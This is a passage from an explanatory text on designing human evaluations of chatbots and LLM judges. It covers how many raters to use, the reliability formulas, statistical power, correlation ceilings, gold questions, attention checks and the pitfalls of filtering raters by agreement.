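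| 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 2 | 4 |

Each extra rater raises reliability by less than the one before. When r is 0.30, the second rater adds 0.16, the third 0.10 and the tenth 0.02. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) shows the same pattern for essay scores, with the largest gain between one rater and two.

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on their word-similarity ratings. They estimated r from only two ratings per word pair and used it to predict the reliability of averages of up to 13 ratings. The predictions closely matched the reliability they measured by comparing two separate groups of raters, which took 26 ratings per pair. A small pilot can therefore be enough to plan a study, but theirs covered 353 word pairs, and ten Hove and colleagues advise using at least three raters to estimate an ICC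 accurately. If a pilot puts r between 0.20 and 0.40, a reliability of 0.75 could require anywhere from 5 to 12 raters, so a cautious team would plan for 12.

The number of raters needed also depends on which ICC goes into the formula. In the 1979 table of six items and four raters, the consistency ICC, ICC(C,1), was 0.71 and the agreement ICC, ICC(A,1), was 0.29. A reliability of 0.90 would take 4 raters by the consistency figure and 23 by the agreement figure. In most crowdsourced studies different responses have different raters, so the agreement figure is safer to use.

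### What the formula assumes

The formula divides the error by k because it assumes that raters err independently. Raters who see one another's scores break this assumption. Narayanan describes three experts who rated news summaries in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. If alpha stands in for r, the reliability of the three experts' average rises from 0.68 to 0.88 with no new raters. Some of that gain may come from the experts correcting real mistakes and some from copying each other.

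A bias that all raters share, like the preference for confident answers in the tax example, also breaks the assumption. It can add to the item variance, which raises r and lowers the number of raters the formula gives, even though the ratings are less accurate.

Raters in the pilot and the main study must also come from the same population, and the items must be as varied as those in the pilot. A team that estimates r from its own colleagues' ratings can't assume that r will be the same for raters on Prolific.

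Clearer instructions or better screening may also raise reliability without adding raters. If they increased r from 0.30 to 0.40, the number of raters needed per response for a reliability of 0.75 would fall from 7 to 5, and a study of 500 responses would need 1,000 fewer ratings.

### Scoring a response or comparing chatbots

The formula concerns the reliability of each response's score. A team needs these scores to be reliable if it wants to find the worst responses or check whether an LLM judge rates responses as people do. It can tolerate noisier scores if it only wants to know which of two chatbots is better on average.

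In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in English-Chinese machine translations by 13 systems. When pairs of raters were compared on one document at a time, they ranked the systems quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. When the same pairs were compared over all the documents that both had rated, the correlation was 0.85.

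Suppose n responses from one chatbot each get k ratings. If the responses are a random sample and rater severity is negligible, the standard error of the chatbot's average score is:

standard error = √(V(item) / n + V(rem) / (n k))

The product n k is the total number of ratings, so a fixed budget fixes the second term. The first term gets smaller only when the team rates more responses. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, an item variance of 0.3 and a remainder variance of 0.5, the choices look like this:

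| Design | Standard error of the chatbot's average | Reliability of one response's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 responses, 1 rating each | 0.028 | 0.38 |
| 333 responses, 3 ratings each | 0.037 | 0.64 |
| 200 responses, 5 ratings each | 0.045 | 0.75 |
| 100 responses, 10 ratings each | 0.059 | 0.86 |

The best design for comparing chatbots gives the least reliable scores for individual responses. With five ratings per response, the team would need 500 responses, or 2,500 ratings, to get a standard error of 0.028.

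Riley and colleagues used real ratings to test whether it is better to rate more documents once or fewer documents twice. Three raters had scored every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of those ratings. They measured how often a second study would agree with all the significant differences found in a first. Rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They warn that their raters were experts and that the result may apply less well to non-experts. They also cite a 2015 study of crowdworkers by Graham and colleagues, which found that an accurate score for a single translated segment required at least 15 ratings. The recommendations of 1 and 15 ratings differ partly because the raters differ, but mainly because the first is for ranking systems and the second is for scoring segments.

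The rule of preferring more items has exceptions. If each item is expensive to produce, as with recorded conversations between people and chatbots, several ratings of each can be worthwhile. When an item costs c times as much as a rating, the standard error for a given budget is lowest at about k = √(c × V(rem) / V(item)) ratings per item. With the variances above and items that cost ten times as much as ratings, k is 4. If a team cares only about one fixed list of questions and the responses it has already collected, sampling of items adds no error, and only the total number of ratings matters.

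With only one rating per response, researchers also can't estimate a study's reliability, because they can't separate item variance from error. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most responses and several for a random subset.

### When raters differ in severity

The table above leaves out severity. Suppose V(rater) is 0.2 and each chatbot has its own group of 50 workers, who give 20 ratings each. One group will be harsher than the other by chance. This adds V(rater) / 50, or 0.004, to the squared standard error of each chatbot's average. The standard error rises from 0.028 to 0.069 with 1,000 responses, and from 0.045 to 0.077 with 200. Having more responses now helps less, because most of the error comes from the choice of workers. Even with unlimited responses, the standard error could not fall below 0.063 unless the team recruited more workers.

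The better solution is to have each worker rate equal numbers of responses from both chatbots, so that differences in workers' severity cancel out. With 1,000 responses per chatbot, the standard error of the difference is then 0.040, compared with 0.098 when a separate group of workers rates each chatbot. A gap of 0.1 points would be two and a half standard errors with shared workers, but only about one with separate groups.

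Riley and colleagues found that giving one rater every system's translation of the same document roughly doubled the stability of the English-German rankings, compared with assigning translations without that rule. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread also helped, but most in studies that had not grouped the translations. This is good evidence for deciding who rates what before collecting ratings, rather than relying on a correction afterwards.

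Even when the same workers rate both chatbots, their preferences affect the gap between the chatbots' scores. One worker may like the friendlier chatbot and another the more concise one. These preferences average out only with more workers, so a thousand responses rated by the same three people would still be a weak basis for choosing a chatbot.

### Testing the habit of using three raters

Three ratings per item is the usual choice. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviewed Likert-scale human evaluations from a large 2019 NLP conference and found that 57 percent of the experiments collected three ratings per item. Mei and colleagues' more recent review also found a median of three. In *F-Actor* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue models, 12 computer science researchers each rated 60 dialogue samples, with three ratings per sample. Each session took nearly an hour, which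 helps explain why researchers seldom collect more.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace the custom of using three to five ratings to the 2008 study by Snow and colleagues. They object that this study was about labels for machine learning in general, not about evaluating finished models. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes a test of whether a language model can replace human raters, gives a better argument for using at least three. With only two people, the test just shows which of them the model resembles more, and a third provides something like a consensus to compare the model against. The paper says that more than three would be better.

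Whether three raters per response are enough to compare chatbots depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real difference. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) explains that a power of 0.80 means an 80 percent chance of a significant result when two systems differ, and shows that high power is hard to reach when they perform similarly. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a power of 0.80 requires a true gap about 2.8 times its standard error.

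In the earlier example, five chatbots answered 100 questions, each response received five ratings, and one chatbot averaged 3.9 and another 3.7. If the true gap is 0.2, the variance is 0.3 between responses and 0.5 between ratings of the same response, and rater severity cancels out, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × (0.3 + 0.5 / 5) / 100), or 0.089. This gives a power of about 61 percent. Cutting the ratings to three per response lowers the power to 54 percent, while using the original 2,500 ratings on 500 questions, with one rating per response, raises it to 94 percent. All three power figures are somewhat too low, because both chatbots answer the same questions and the difficulty of a question partly cancels out.

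*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* used more realistic simulations, which included differences in how severely workers rate and how they respond to each model. It estimated these differences from several large datasets with up to 20 ratings per item. With the high variances typical of most of those datasets, three workers and 100 items were too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, four times the gap between 3.9 and 3.7. Even with low variances, detecting a gap of 0.05 (0.2 points on the five-point scale) took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

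The paper concludes that researchers should above all use more workers per item, which seems to conflict with the advice to collect more items. But in its basic setup each worker rates every item, so going from three ratings per item to ten also means going from three workers to ten and more than tripling the total number of ratings. Having more workers reduces the error from individual workers' preferences. The result doesn't show that ten ratings of one response are better than single ratings of ten responses by different people.

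Three raters are often too few for scoring individual responses. At an r of 0.30, the average of three ratings has a reliability of only 0.56. For comparing chatbots, however, three raters are more than necessary when new questions are cheap.

### Why some simulations favor many more raters

Other simulations support collecting far more than three ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated human ratings and the outputs of two models, one drawn from the same distribution as the human ratings and the other from a distorted version of it. They then examined how much data a significance test needed to show that the first model was better. When they scored the models by mean absolute error, the average distance from the human ratings, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. For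 a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, a measure they call Wins, more items with fewer ratings per item worked better.

These results are consistent with those of Riley and colleagues, because the simulated models are judged on how closely they predict human ratings, not on how highly they are rated. Random errors cancel when a team averages ratings, but not when it averages absolute errors, because those count misses above and below as positive. Even a perfect predictor will therefore show some error against a noisy human average. Adding items only makes the estimate of this inflated error more precise, while adding ratings per item reduces the error itself. The advice to use 25 or more raters is therefore much more relevant to a team choosing between two LLM judges than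 to one comparing two chatbots' average scores.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues extended the method to categorical ratings, using five datasets. One of them, DICES, consists of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. When the second model was moderately distorted, a significant result on DICES took at least 1,000 ratings in total if the measure was accuracy, which compares only the most common answers. One rating per conversation worked best. With total variation, which compares the whole split of answers, 500 ratings were enough, and 80 per conversation worked best. This makes sense, because one rating can't show that a conversation divides people 60 to 40.

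However, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That can be enough in the simulation because the second model is a little worse on every item. A real chatbot may be worse only on medical questions or in long conversations, and six conversations could easily miss that. The best number of ratings per conversation also depended on the statistic. For total variation on DICES, 80 gave the lowest p-value, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval. The researchers couldn't afford to validate their results on newly collected data. The study supports choosing the measure before the number of ratings per conversation, but it doesn't establish 80 as a target.

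Both sets of simulations also treated all ratings as independent, although one crowdworker usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real raters along with their ratings. In one of their datasets, the same people rated whole batches of 20 social media comments. Separating the two models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored these batches, but 2,500 when it took them into account. For mean absolute error, the number rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. A power calculation that ignores who gave each rating can therefore underestimate the number of ratings needed by up to a factor of five.

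### How unreliable ratings limit correlations

Noise in human ratings limits how closely the scores of an automatic metric or LLM judge can correlate with them. Consider a perfect predictor that gives every item its true score. Its covariance with the average of k ratings is V(item), because the raters' errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation that it can expect:

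highest correlation = V(item) / (√V(item) × √(V(item) + V(error) / k)) = √(k-rater reliability)

If a single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, even a perfect predictor correlates only about 0.55 with them. The limit rises to 0.75 for the average of three people's ratings and 0.87 for the average of seven.

Noise in the ratings lowers an imperfect judge's correlation by the same proportion as a perfect judge's, so dividing the observed correlation by the limit estimates how well the judge would correlate with noise-free ratings. Suppose one judge correlates 0.50 with single ratings and another correlates 0.70 with averages of seven. The corrected correlations are 0.91 and 0.81, so the judge with the lower published figure may be the better one. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability, and if that estimate is too low, the result can be an impossible correlation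 above 1.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) illustrates the limits with an unusually large set of ratings. About 80 trained raters scored the fluency of 140 short speeches, mostly by learners of English. The average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979, which implies a single-rater reliability of 0.371. A perfect predictor could therefore correlate 0.99 with the group's average, but only about 0.61 with one rater's scores. A typical rater correlated 0.62 with the group's average, and Uehara's automatic scorer correlated 0.82. Doing better than most individual raters is an undemanding standard, because each rater's score includes personal error that the average of 80 does not. The scorer could still improve, since its correlation was below the 0.99 limit.

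Researchers sometimes use the k-rater ICC itself, instead of its square root, as the highest correlation that an ideal model could reach. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does this. The ICC is the expected correlation between the averages of two similar groups of raters, and both averages contain error. An ideal model has no error of its own, so its limit is higher. If the ICC is 0.75, the true limit is 0.87, but using the ICC as the limit would make a judge that reached 0.75 appear perfect.

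Correcting for noise won't fix every low correlation. Narayanan compared an LLM judge with the experts and the crowdworkers who had rated the same news summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version of the judge to 0.55 for one 64 times larger, but agreement with the crowdworkers never rose above 0.06. The average of the five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.91, so noise in their ratings can't explain the 0.04.

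## Tests of gold questions and other ways to screen raters

Careless workers make a study less accurate and more expensive. Suppose the single-rater ICC is 0.30 among workers who read the responses, and one worker in five clicks at random. Two ratings of the same response are then correlated only if both come from workers who read it, which happens 64 percent of the time, so the ICC falls to about 0.19. The team would need 13 raters per response instead of 7 to reach a reliability of 0.75. Removing the random clickers would be cheaper than hiring more raters, if the team could identify them.

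### Checks before, during and after the task

Many teams first screen workers by their records. Mechanical Turk recorded the share of each worker's past tasks that had been approved, and gave the title "Masters" to workers with consistently good records. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of people's preferences between chatbot responses, at first admitted only Masters. To get a more varied group, the researchers then admitted anyone with an approval rate of 97 percent and at least 10,000 approved tasks. They still had to remove 24 workers, who had done only 9.4 percent of the tasks, for writing weak or noncommittal summaries of their conversations. Strict filters can also leave a study dependent on a few people. In this one, 27 workers completed 80 percent of the tasks.

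A worker may have earned a high approval rate on quite different work, such as copying text from receipts, so the rate is weak evidence that they will judge chatbot responses carefully. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recruited only workers with approval rates above 95 percent to judge how long people who posted tweets would stay in a city, then discarded about 30 percent of the answers because of failed checks or random clicking.

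A qualification test or a pilot gives more direct evidence, because workers do the actual task. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used a pilot to choose three Prolific workers for the quality and self-consistency of their judgments. Ratings from such a small group may be very reliable, but they reflect the preferences of only three people.

Attention checks during the task test whether workers are reading the instructions. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), one question in every ten was an attention check, and the researchers excluded workers who failed it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a more lenient rule. Three of every 30 posts contained an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. If there were five labels, someone clicking at random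 would pass about 10 percent of the time. Passing an attention check also doesn't show that a worker thought about the responses.

Teams can also show a worker the same item twice and compare the two ratings. This catches people who click at random, but not very efficiently, because two random clicks on a five-point scale match 20 percent of the time and fall within one point of each other 52 percent of the time. It doesn't catch someone who gives everything a 4, since their two ratings always match.

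A minimum time per task catches people who answer faster than anyone could read. Yu and colleagues set theirs at five seconds. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) excluded a respondent who took more than eight hours, which exceeded the platform's limit. Speed is a poor guide to quality between these limits. In all three rounds of Ji and colleagues' data collection, the workers who failed quality control were slightly slower than those who passed. In one round they took 7.6 minutes per conversation, compared with 6.9. Some may have left the conversation open while they did something else.

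After the task, researchers often look for straight-lining, which means giving the same answer throughout. The StackOverflow researchers excluded workers who did this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found three such cases but kept them in the main analysis, because straight-lining had not been listed as a reason for exclusion before the study began. The three were dropped only to check whether the results changed. Keeping them was sensible, because a worker who happens to draw 20 good responses may honestly rate every one a four.

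Using many checks together screens out more of the careful workers. A careful worker with a 95 percent chance of passing each of five independent checks has only a 77 percent chance of passing all five.

### Gold questions as a test and as training

Gold questions test a worker's ratings directly. In some early crowdsourcing studies, researchers hid gold questions among the ordinary ones and used the answers afterward to estimate each worker's error rate. CrowdFlower, a company that distributed small tasks through Mechanical Turk and other sources of labor, used gold questions during the work to train and screen workers. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, describe how this worked when people judged whether products matched a shopper's search. Workers first had to pass a training round of 20 gold judgments, with feedback on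 their mistakes. Of the 149 people who did the training, 116 passed. After that, workers saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary ones, and when they got a gold question wrong, they saw an explanation of the right answer. Workers whose accuracy was too low were warned and then blocked.

Writing gold questions by hand is slow, and if a team keeps reusing a small set, workers can come to recognize it. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed "programmatic gold", in which a program generates the questions. For example, it can take a business listing known to be correct and change the address, so that the right answer is to report the error. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that Oleson and colleagues found this could increase the proportion of gold questions and produce high-quality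 data without increasing costs. The method suits tasks with errors that a program can plant, such as a chatbot's response replaced with a reply to some other question. It is harder to use for testing finer judgments, because a program can't easily write a response that deserves exactly a 3.

Hettiachchi and colleagues compared visible gold (gold questions that show workers how they did) with several other ways to improve quality. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, and the researchers scored the overlap with the correct boxes. The ordinary task scored 73.7, and visible gold raised this to 75.5. None of the other methods helped. Paying in proportion to the number of faces gave 69.1, and promising a bonus after the task gave 59.5. In further tests, they combined gold at the start with gold throughout the task, and added warnings and bonuses. Their best version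 scored about 7 percent higher than the ordinary task. They also cite experiments by Gadiraju and colleagues in which training with gold questions improved performance by 5 percent and reduced the time taken by 40 percent across four kinds of task.

All of these tasks had right answers. When a team gives feedback on chatbot ratings, it teaches workers its own standard. This helps if the quality being rated has a clear definition, such as whether a response contradicts an earlier one. Training defeats the purpose if the team wants to know which responses ordinary people like. Trained workers will also agree more because they have learned the same rules, so a higher ICC after training doesn't prove the ratings are more accurate.

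The mix of gold answers matters too, because workers learn from it which answers to expect. Le and colleagues ran five versions of their task at once. The product did not match the search in 83 percent of the ordinary questions and in 8 to 84 percent of the gold questions, depending on the version. As the share of non-matching gold questions rose, individual accuracy rose steadily from 69 to 79 percent. But workers could have scored 83 percent by answering "not matching" every time, so some of the rise may only mean that they had learned to favor that answer. The majority vote was most accurate, at 88 percent, when matching and non-matching products were almost equally common in the gold questions. It was 85 percent accurate when the gold questions had nearly the same mix as the ordinary ones. Each version ran only once, with 17 to 37 workers who passed the training, so the three-point difference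 isn't strong evidence. Still, a team that uses only terrible responses as gold risks teaching its workers to give low scores.

### Choosing a pass mark

A pass mark should exclude people who guess and keep people who make occasional mistakes. If a worker gets each gold question right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least 4 right out of 5 = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a test has five gold questions with two choices each and a pass mark of four, someone who guesses passes 19 percent of the time. A worker who is right 90 percent of the time passes 92 percent of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the guesser's chance of passing falls to 5 percent, while the accurate worker's hardly changes.

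Gold questions on a five-point scale need some tolerance, because careful people may differ over whether a response deserves a 4 or a 5. Suppose the team accepts any answer within one point of the gold rating. If the gold rating is 2, 3 or 4, three of the five points count as correct, so someone clicking at random has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it is 1 or 5, only two points count, so the chance falls to 40 percent.

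| Worker | Chance of getting one question right | At least 4 of 5 right | At least 8 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two choices | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Clicks at random on five points, gold ratings of 2 to 4 | 60% | 34% | 17% |
| Clicks at random on five points, gold ratings of 1 or 5 | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Usually correct | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Gold questions with middling ratings are therefore poor at catching random clickers, and even worse at catching people who always give the same rating. A worker who always clicks 3 passes every gold question with a rating of 2, 3 or 4. An equal mix of very good and very bad responses works best. With ten such questions, someone who always gives the same rating can get at most five right, and a random clicker rarely gets eight.

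With a pass mark, whether a mediocre worker stays in the study is largely luck. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of passing with five gold questions and a 38 percent chance with ten.

### How many gold questions to use

Every gold question takes time that a worker could have spent on a new response. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between the two for tasks in which people estimate a number. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's bias plus random noise. They estimate each worker's bias from the gold questions and subtract it from that worker's other answers.

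Suppose each worker answers L questions, of which g are gold, and each ordinary item gets k ratings. The error variance of an item's corrected average is:

error variance = (V(rem) / k) × (1 + 1 / g)

The 1 / g term accounts for the error in estimating a worker's bias from only g answers. More gold questions shrink that term, but they leave fewer ordinary ratings, so k falls in proportion to L − g. The best g minimizes (1 + 1 / g) / (L − g) and is roughly the square root of L. A worker who answers 20 questions should get 4 gold ones. Using 10 would increase the error variance by 41 percent, and using only 1 would increase it by 35 percent.

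The rule gives a slightly higher number of gold questions if workers also differ in how noisy they are. With 20 questions, the best number is then 5. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the simpler version of the rule on 386 people's predictions of football scores and 155 students' guesses at the prices of household goods. It matched the best number well for football and gave too few gold questions for prices, though this did little harm to accuracy.

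Teams need even fewer gold questions if they also estimate each worker's bias by comparing their answers on ordinary items with other workers' answers. The best number of gold questions per worker is then about L divided by the square root of the number of items, or about one if each worker gives 20 ratings and there are 500 items. However, this method depends heavily on having the right model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers but analyzed the data as if nobody was biased, the method needed almost half of each worker's questions to be gold and still did worse than the simpler approach.

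The square-root rule is for correcting workers' scores, not for deciding whom to exclude. Four two-choice questions are a poor test for excluding workers. If the pass mark is three, 31 percent of guessers pass. If it is four, only 6 percent do, but an honest worker who is right 90 percent of the time fails 34 percent of the time. A team that wants to exclude workers needs either more gold questions or questions that are much harder to answer correctly by guessing.

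### Why gold is difficult for dialogue

Few chatbot responses have one correct rating. If someone says that her cat has died, one reasonable worker may give a short, warm reply a 5 and another may give it a 3 because it offers no practical help. Using this response as a gold question would penalize one of them for a reasonable rating. Responses that nobody could disagree about avoid this problem, but they are also the easiest to judge, so a worker can pass by recognizing gibberish and still rate everything else carelessly.

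Researchers can also attach the gold to a factual question about the same item. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, asked crowdworkers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend who was preparing a speech. Because this is a matter of opinion, they first asked which side the argument took and used that question as the test. At least a fifth of each worker's judgments were on test questions, and the researchers excluded workers who got 20 percent or more of them wrong. A team that rates chatbots could similarly ask whether a response recommends the train or the bus before asking how helpful it is. Correct answers show that a worker has read the response, but not that the rating is thoughtful.

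Toledo and colleagues also asked workers to choose the better of two arguments. They tested this judgment directly with pairs on which at least 90 percent of earlier workers had agreed. They set a looser limit for these questions, discarding workers who got 30 percent or more wrong. Such a test is fair only if the majority is right for good reasons. In the earlier example of tax answers, nearly everyone prefers the confident answer, so gold questions like these would exclude the one worker who knows tax law.

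### A deliberately bad chatbot

Ji and colleagues had workers rate their own live conversations, so they used a control system instead of gold questions. They also objected that gold items are usually of high quality, so a worker who scores everything high passes every check. In their experience, many workers try this. The objection holds when all the gold items are good, but a mix of good and bad items would catch these workers.

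Their control system provides the bad items. Each worker talked to six chatbots in random order, without knowing that one was the control. The control picked a random reply from a collection of dialogues and replaced some of its words with words from another dialogue. For example, when a user asked how it was, it replied, "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job." After each conversation, the worker rated seven statements about the chatbot, so each worker gave 35 ratings for the real chatbots and 7 for the control.

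Ji and colleagues then tested whether each worker rated the control significantly lower than the others, and excluded anyone with a p-value of 0.05 or more. Someone clicking at random should pass no more than about 5 percent of the time, and someone who scores everything high will fail. Because the test compares workers only with themselves, it doesn't penalize them for rating harshly or disagreeing with other people. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* describes a similar use of low-quality test dialogues with finished transcripts.

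The test can still exclude careful workers. The weakest real chatbots averaged only about 29 out of 100, so a worker who drew several of them might reasonably have rated the control almost as highly as the real chatbots. The test is also easy to pass, and a worker who can tell nonsense from English may be unable to tell a good chatbot from a slightly better one.

In the first round, 69.5 percent of 249 workers passed. When Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment, only 56.0 percent of 248 passed. That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the second group of workers was probably different in some way. In a third round, where workers were assigned a topic instead of choosing one, 69.0 percent passed. Low pay may have contributed to the failures. Workers got 99 cents for six conversations of almost seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour, so the pass rates may not apply to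 Prolific, where the minimum is $8 an hour.

The workers who passed also agreed with one another far more than those who failed. Ji and colleagues correlated the ratings of pairs of workers who had done the same task. The most common correlations among workers who passed were between 0.6 and 0.7, while correlations among those who failed were spread almost evenly across nearly the whole possible range, much as they would be for random answers. This is good evidence that the test separated attentive workers from inattentive ones, because passing did not depend on agreeing with other workers.

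### What the repeat run shows

The main result is a correlation of 0.969 between the ten chatbots' average scores in the first two rounds. The significance tests also gave the same result in both rounds for 82 percent of chatbot pairs. This agreement is impressive given that workers could talk about any topic they liked, but much of it is due to the choice of chatbots.

The ten chatbots were five models, each with and without an invented personality. They fall into two groups: six had average standardized scores between 0.17 and 0.53 in the first round, and the other four scored between −0.24 and −0.09. Any method that can tell these groups apart will produce a high correlation. For the top six alone, the correlation is about 0.82, and the bottom three reversed their order in the second round. The method therefore separates good chatbots from bad ones very dependably, but is less dependable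 for chatbots of similar quality, which researchers most often want to compare.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.969 is due to screening, because Ji and colleagues give no correlation with the failed workers included. A rough calculation suggests that it would still have been high. Suppose the failed workers' ratings were pure noise, with the same spread as the random error in everyone else's. Adding them back would pull the chatbots' averages together, but it would do so for all ten and would add ratings, so the correlation would fall only to about 0.95. Screening matters more when the chatbots are close, as the top six are, and their correlation would fall from 0.82 to about 0.74.

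### Gold questions for preference data

Companies that train chatbots pay people to choose the better of two responses, but can't see how hard each person is trying. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between a company and a worker. The company announces a base payment and a bonus for doing well enough on the gold questions, and the worker then decides how much effort the bonus is worth.

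Adding gold questions makes the test's verdict more reliable, but less so than if effort were fixed, because workers respond to the test. As it becomes more precise, a worker can safely aim closer to the pass mark, and someone just above the mark may still fail by chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that if the company keeps effort at the level it prefers, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 4.5, whereas with fixed effort it would practically disappear. They suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, which is practical for someone who labels data for weeks but not for a crowdworker who rates 20 responses.

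They derive two criteria for good gold questions. The answer should be certain, because a worker who disagrees with a debatable answer looks the same as one who guesses. The questions should also have the same format as the ordinary ones, so that workers treat them the same way. To find such questions, they use a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people will prefer, and pick the pairs it is most confident about. On most of the six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence. They suggest that experts then check the selection.

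This method has a drawback for teams that use human ratings to check an LLM judge. Workers who disagree with the reward model are more likely to be excluded, so the remaining workers will tend to share its preferences. If the judge was trained on data similar to the reward model's, it will appear to agree with people more than it does.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their criteria on 90 Prolific workers. Each worker saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine were gold questions, and everyone knew that a bonus depended on them. For 45 workers, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular response. The researchers then compared workers who got both gold questions right with those who made at least one mistake, using accuracy on the other seven pairs:

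| Type of gold question | Both right | At least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary format | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The experiment can't establish that one type of question is better at identifying good workers. The larger gap for questions in the ordinary format suggests that they are better, as the theory predicts, but the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and each worker answered just seven other questions. The standard error of that difference would be about 5 points even if half of each group had failed, which would give the most precise comparison.

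The instructions may also have confused some careful people. In one printed example, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the instruction is to select the response that explains how. A worker who stuck to the task of choosing the safer response would have failed. All nine questions had fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to questions about which response is friendlier or more interesting.

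### Removing raters who disagree

Some teams screen raters without gold questions by removing the workers whose ratings differ most from everyone else's. This seems reasonable, since random clickers do disagree with other people. But because the ICC measures how much raters agree, recalculating it without the people who agree least will almost always give a higher value, whether or not the ratings have improved.

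The effect appears even in ratings that contain no information. If ten workers all click at random on the same 20 responses, the correlations between their 45 pairs will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The best-matched pair will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 by chance. A team that kept removing the worst-fitting worker until two remained could end up close to that figure and describe the ratings as moderately reliable.

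Yu and colleagues used a version of this procedure. They collected five human answers per tweet and ran a program called MACE, which estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. They removed the least competent worker, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated these steps until alpha reached at least 0.6 in each batch. Because they kept removing workers until alpha was high enough, their final average of 0.68 can't show that the task produces reliable answers. The filtering left an average of 2.5 human answers per tweet. Labels the researchers collected from language models matched the combined human labels for only 36 percent of tweets. This doesn't show which labels were wrong, but nobody could have detected the mismatch from the alpha of 0.68.

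Removing raters can also change agreement simply by changing which items remain. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one of three people had labeled an emotion in only 184 of 1,677 items. When the researchers filtered the data using that person's labels, the agreement score between the other two rose from 0.38 to 0.49, although neither had changed any answers. The paper concludes that agreement after filtering describes the remaining data and is not a corrected value for the original data.

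Disagreement is a weak sign of carelessness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several filters and found that many careless workers were indistinguishable from careful ones. The easiest to identify gave nearly the same answer every time, but filters based on agreement had trouble detecting them, because someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often. MACE worked well only when it removed fewer than about 2 to 4 percent of workers. Removing more distorted the range of opinions in the data. According to *NUTMEG* (2025), standard methods can also mistake a group with consistently different opinions for a group of bad workers. In simulations of relevance judgments, Vuurens, Eickhoff and colleagues (2011) found that majority voting and gold questions were less resistant to careless workers than many people believe.

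A team can avoid the circularity by screening workers on evidence that isn't used to calculate the ICC, such as gold questions, a control system or repeated items. If all ten workers in the example above were clicking at random, removing those who failed a separate test would leave the expected correlation between the others at zero. If some workers were careful and others weren't, the ICC would rise, and the increase would be evidence that the screening had worked.

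Toledo and colleagues removed workers who had low agreement with others about which side an argument took, then reported an average kappa of 0.69 for that question. They did the same for choices between two arguments and reported 0.42. Both figures partly reflect the filtering. When asking whether to recommend an argument, they screened workers with the question about sides and removed those who said yes at least 80 percent of the time, but they didn't filter on agreement about the recommendations. Kappa for that question was only 0.1.

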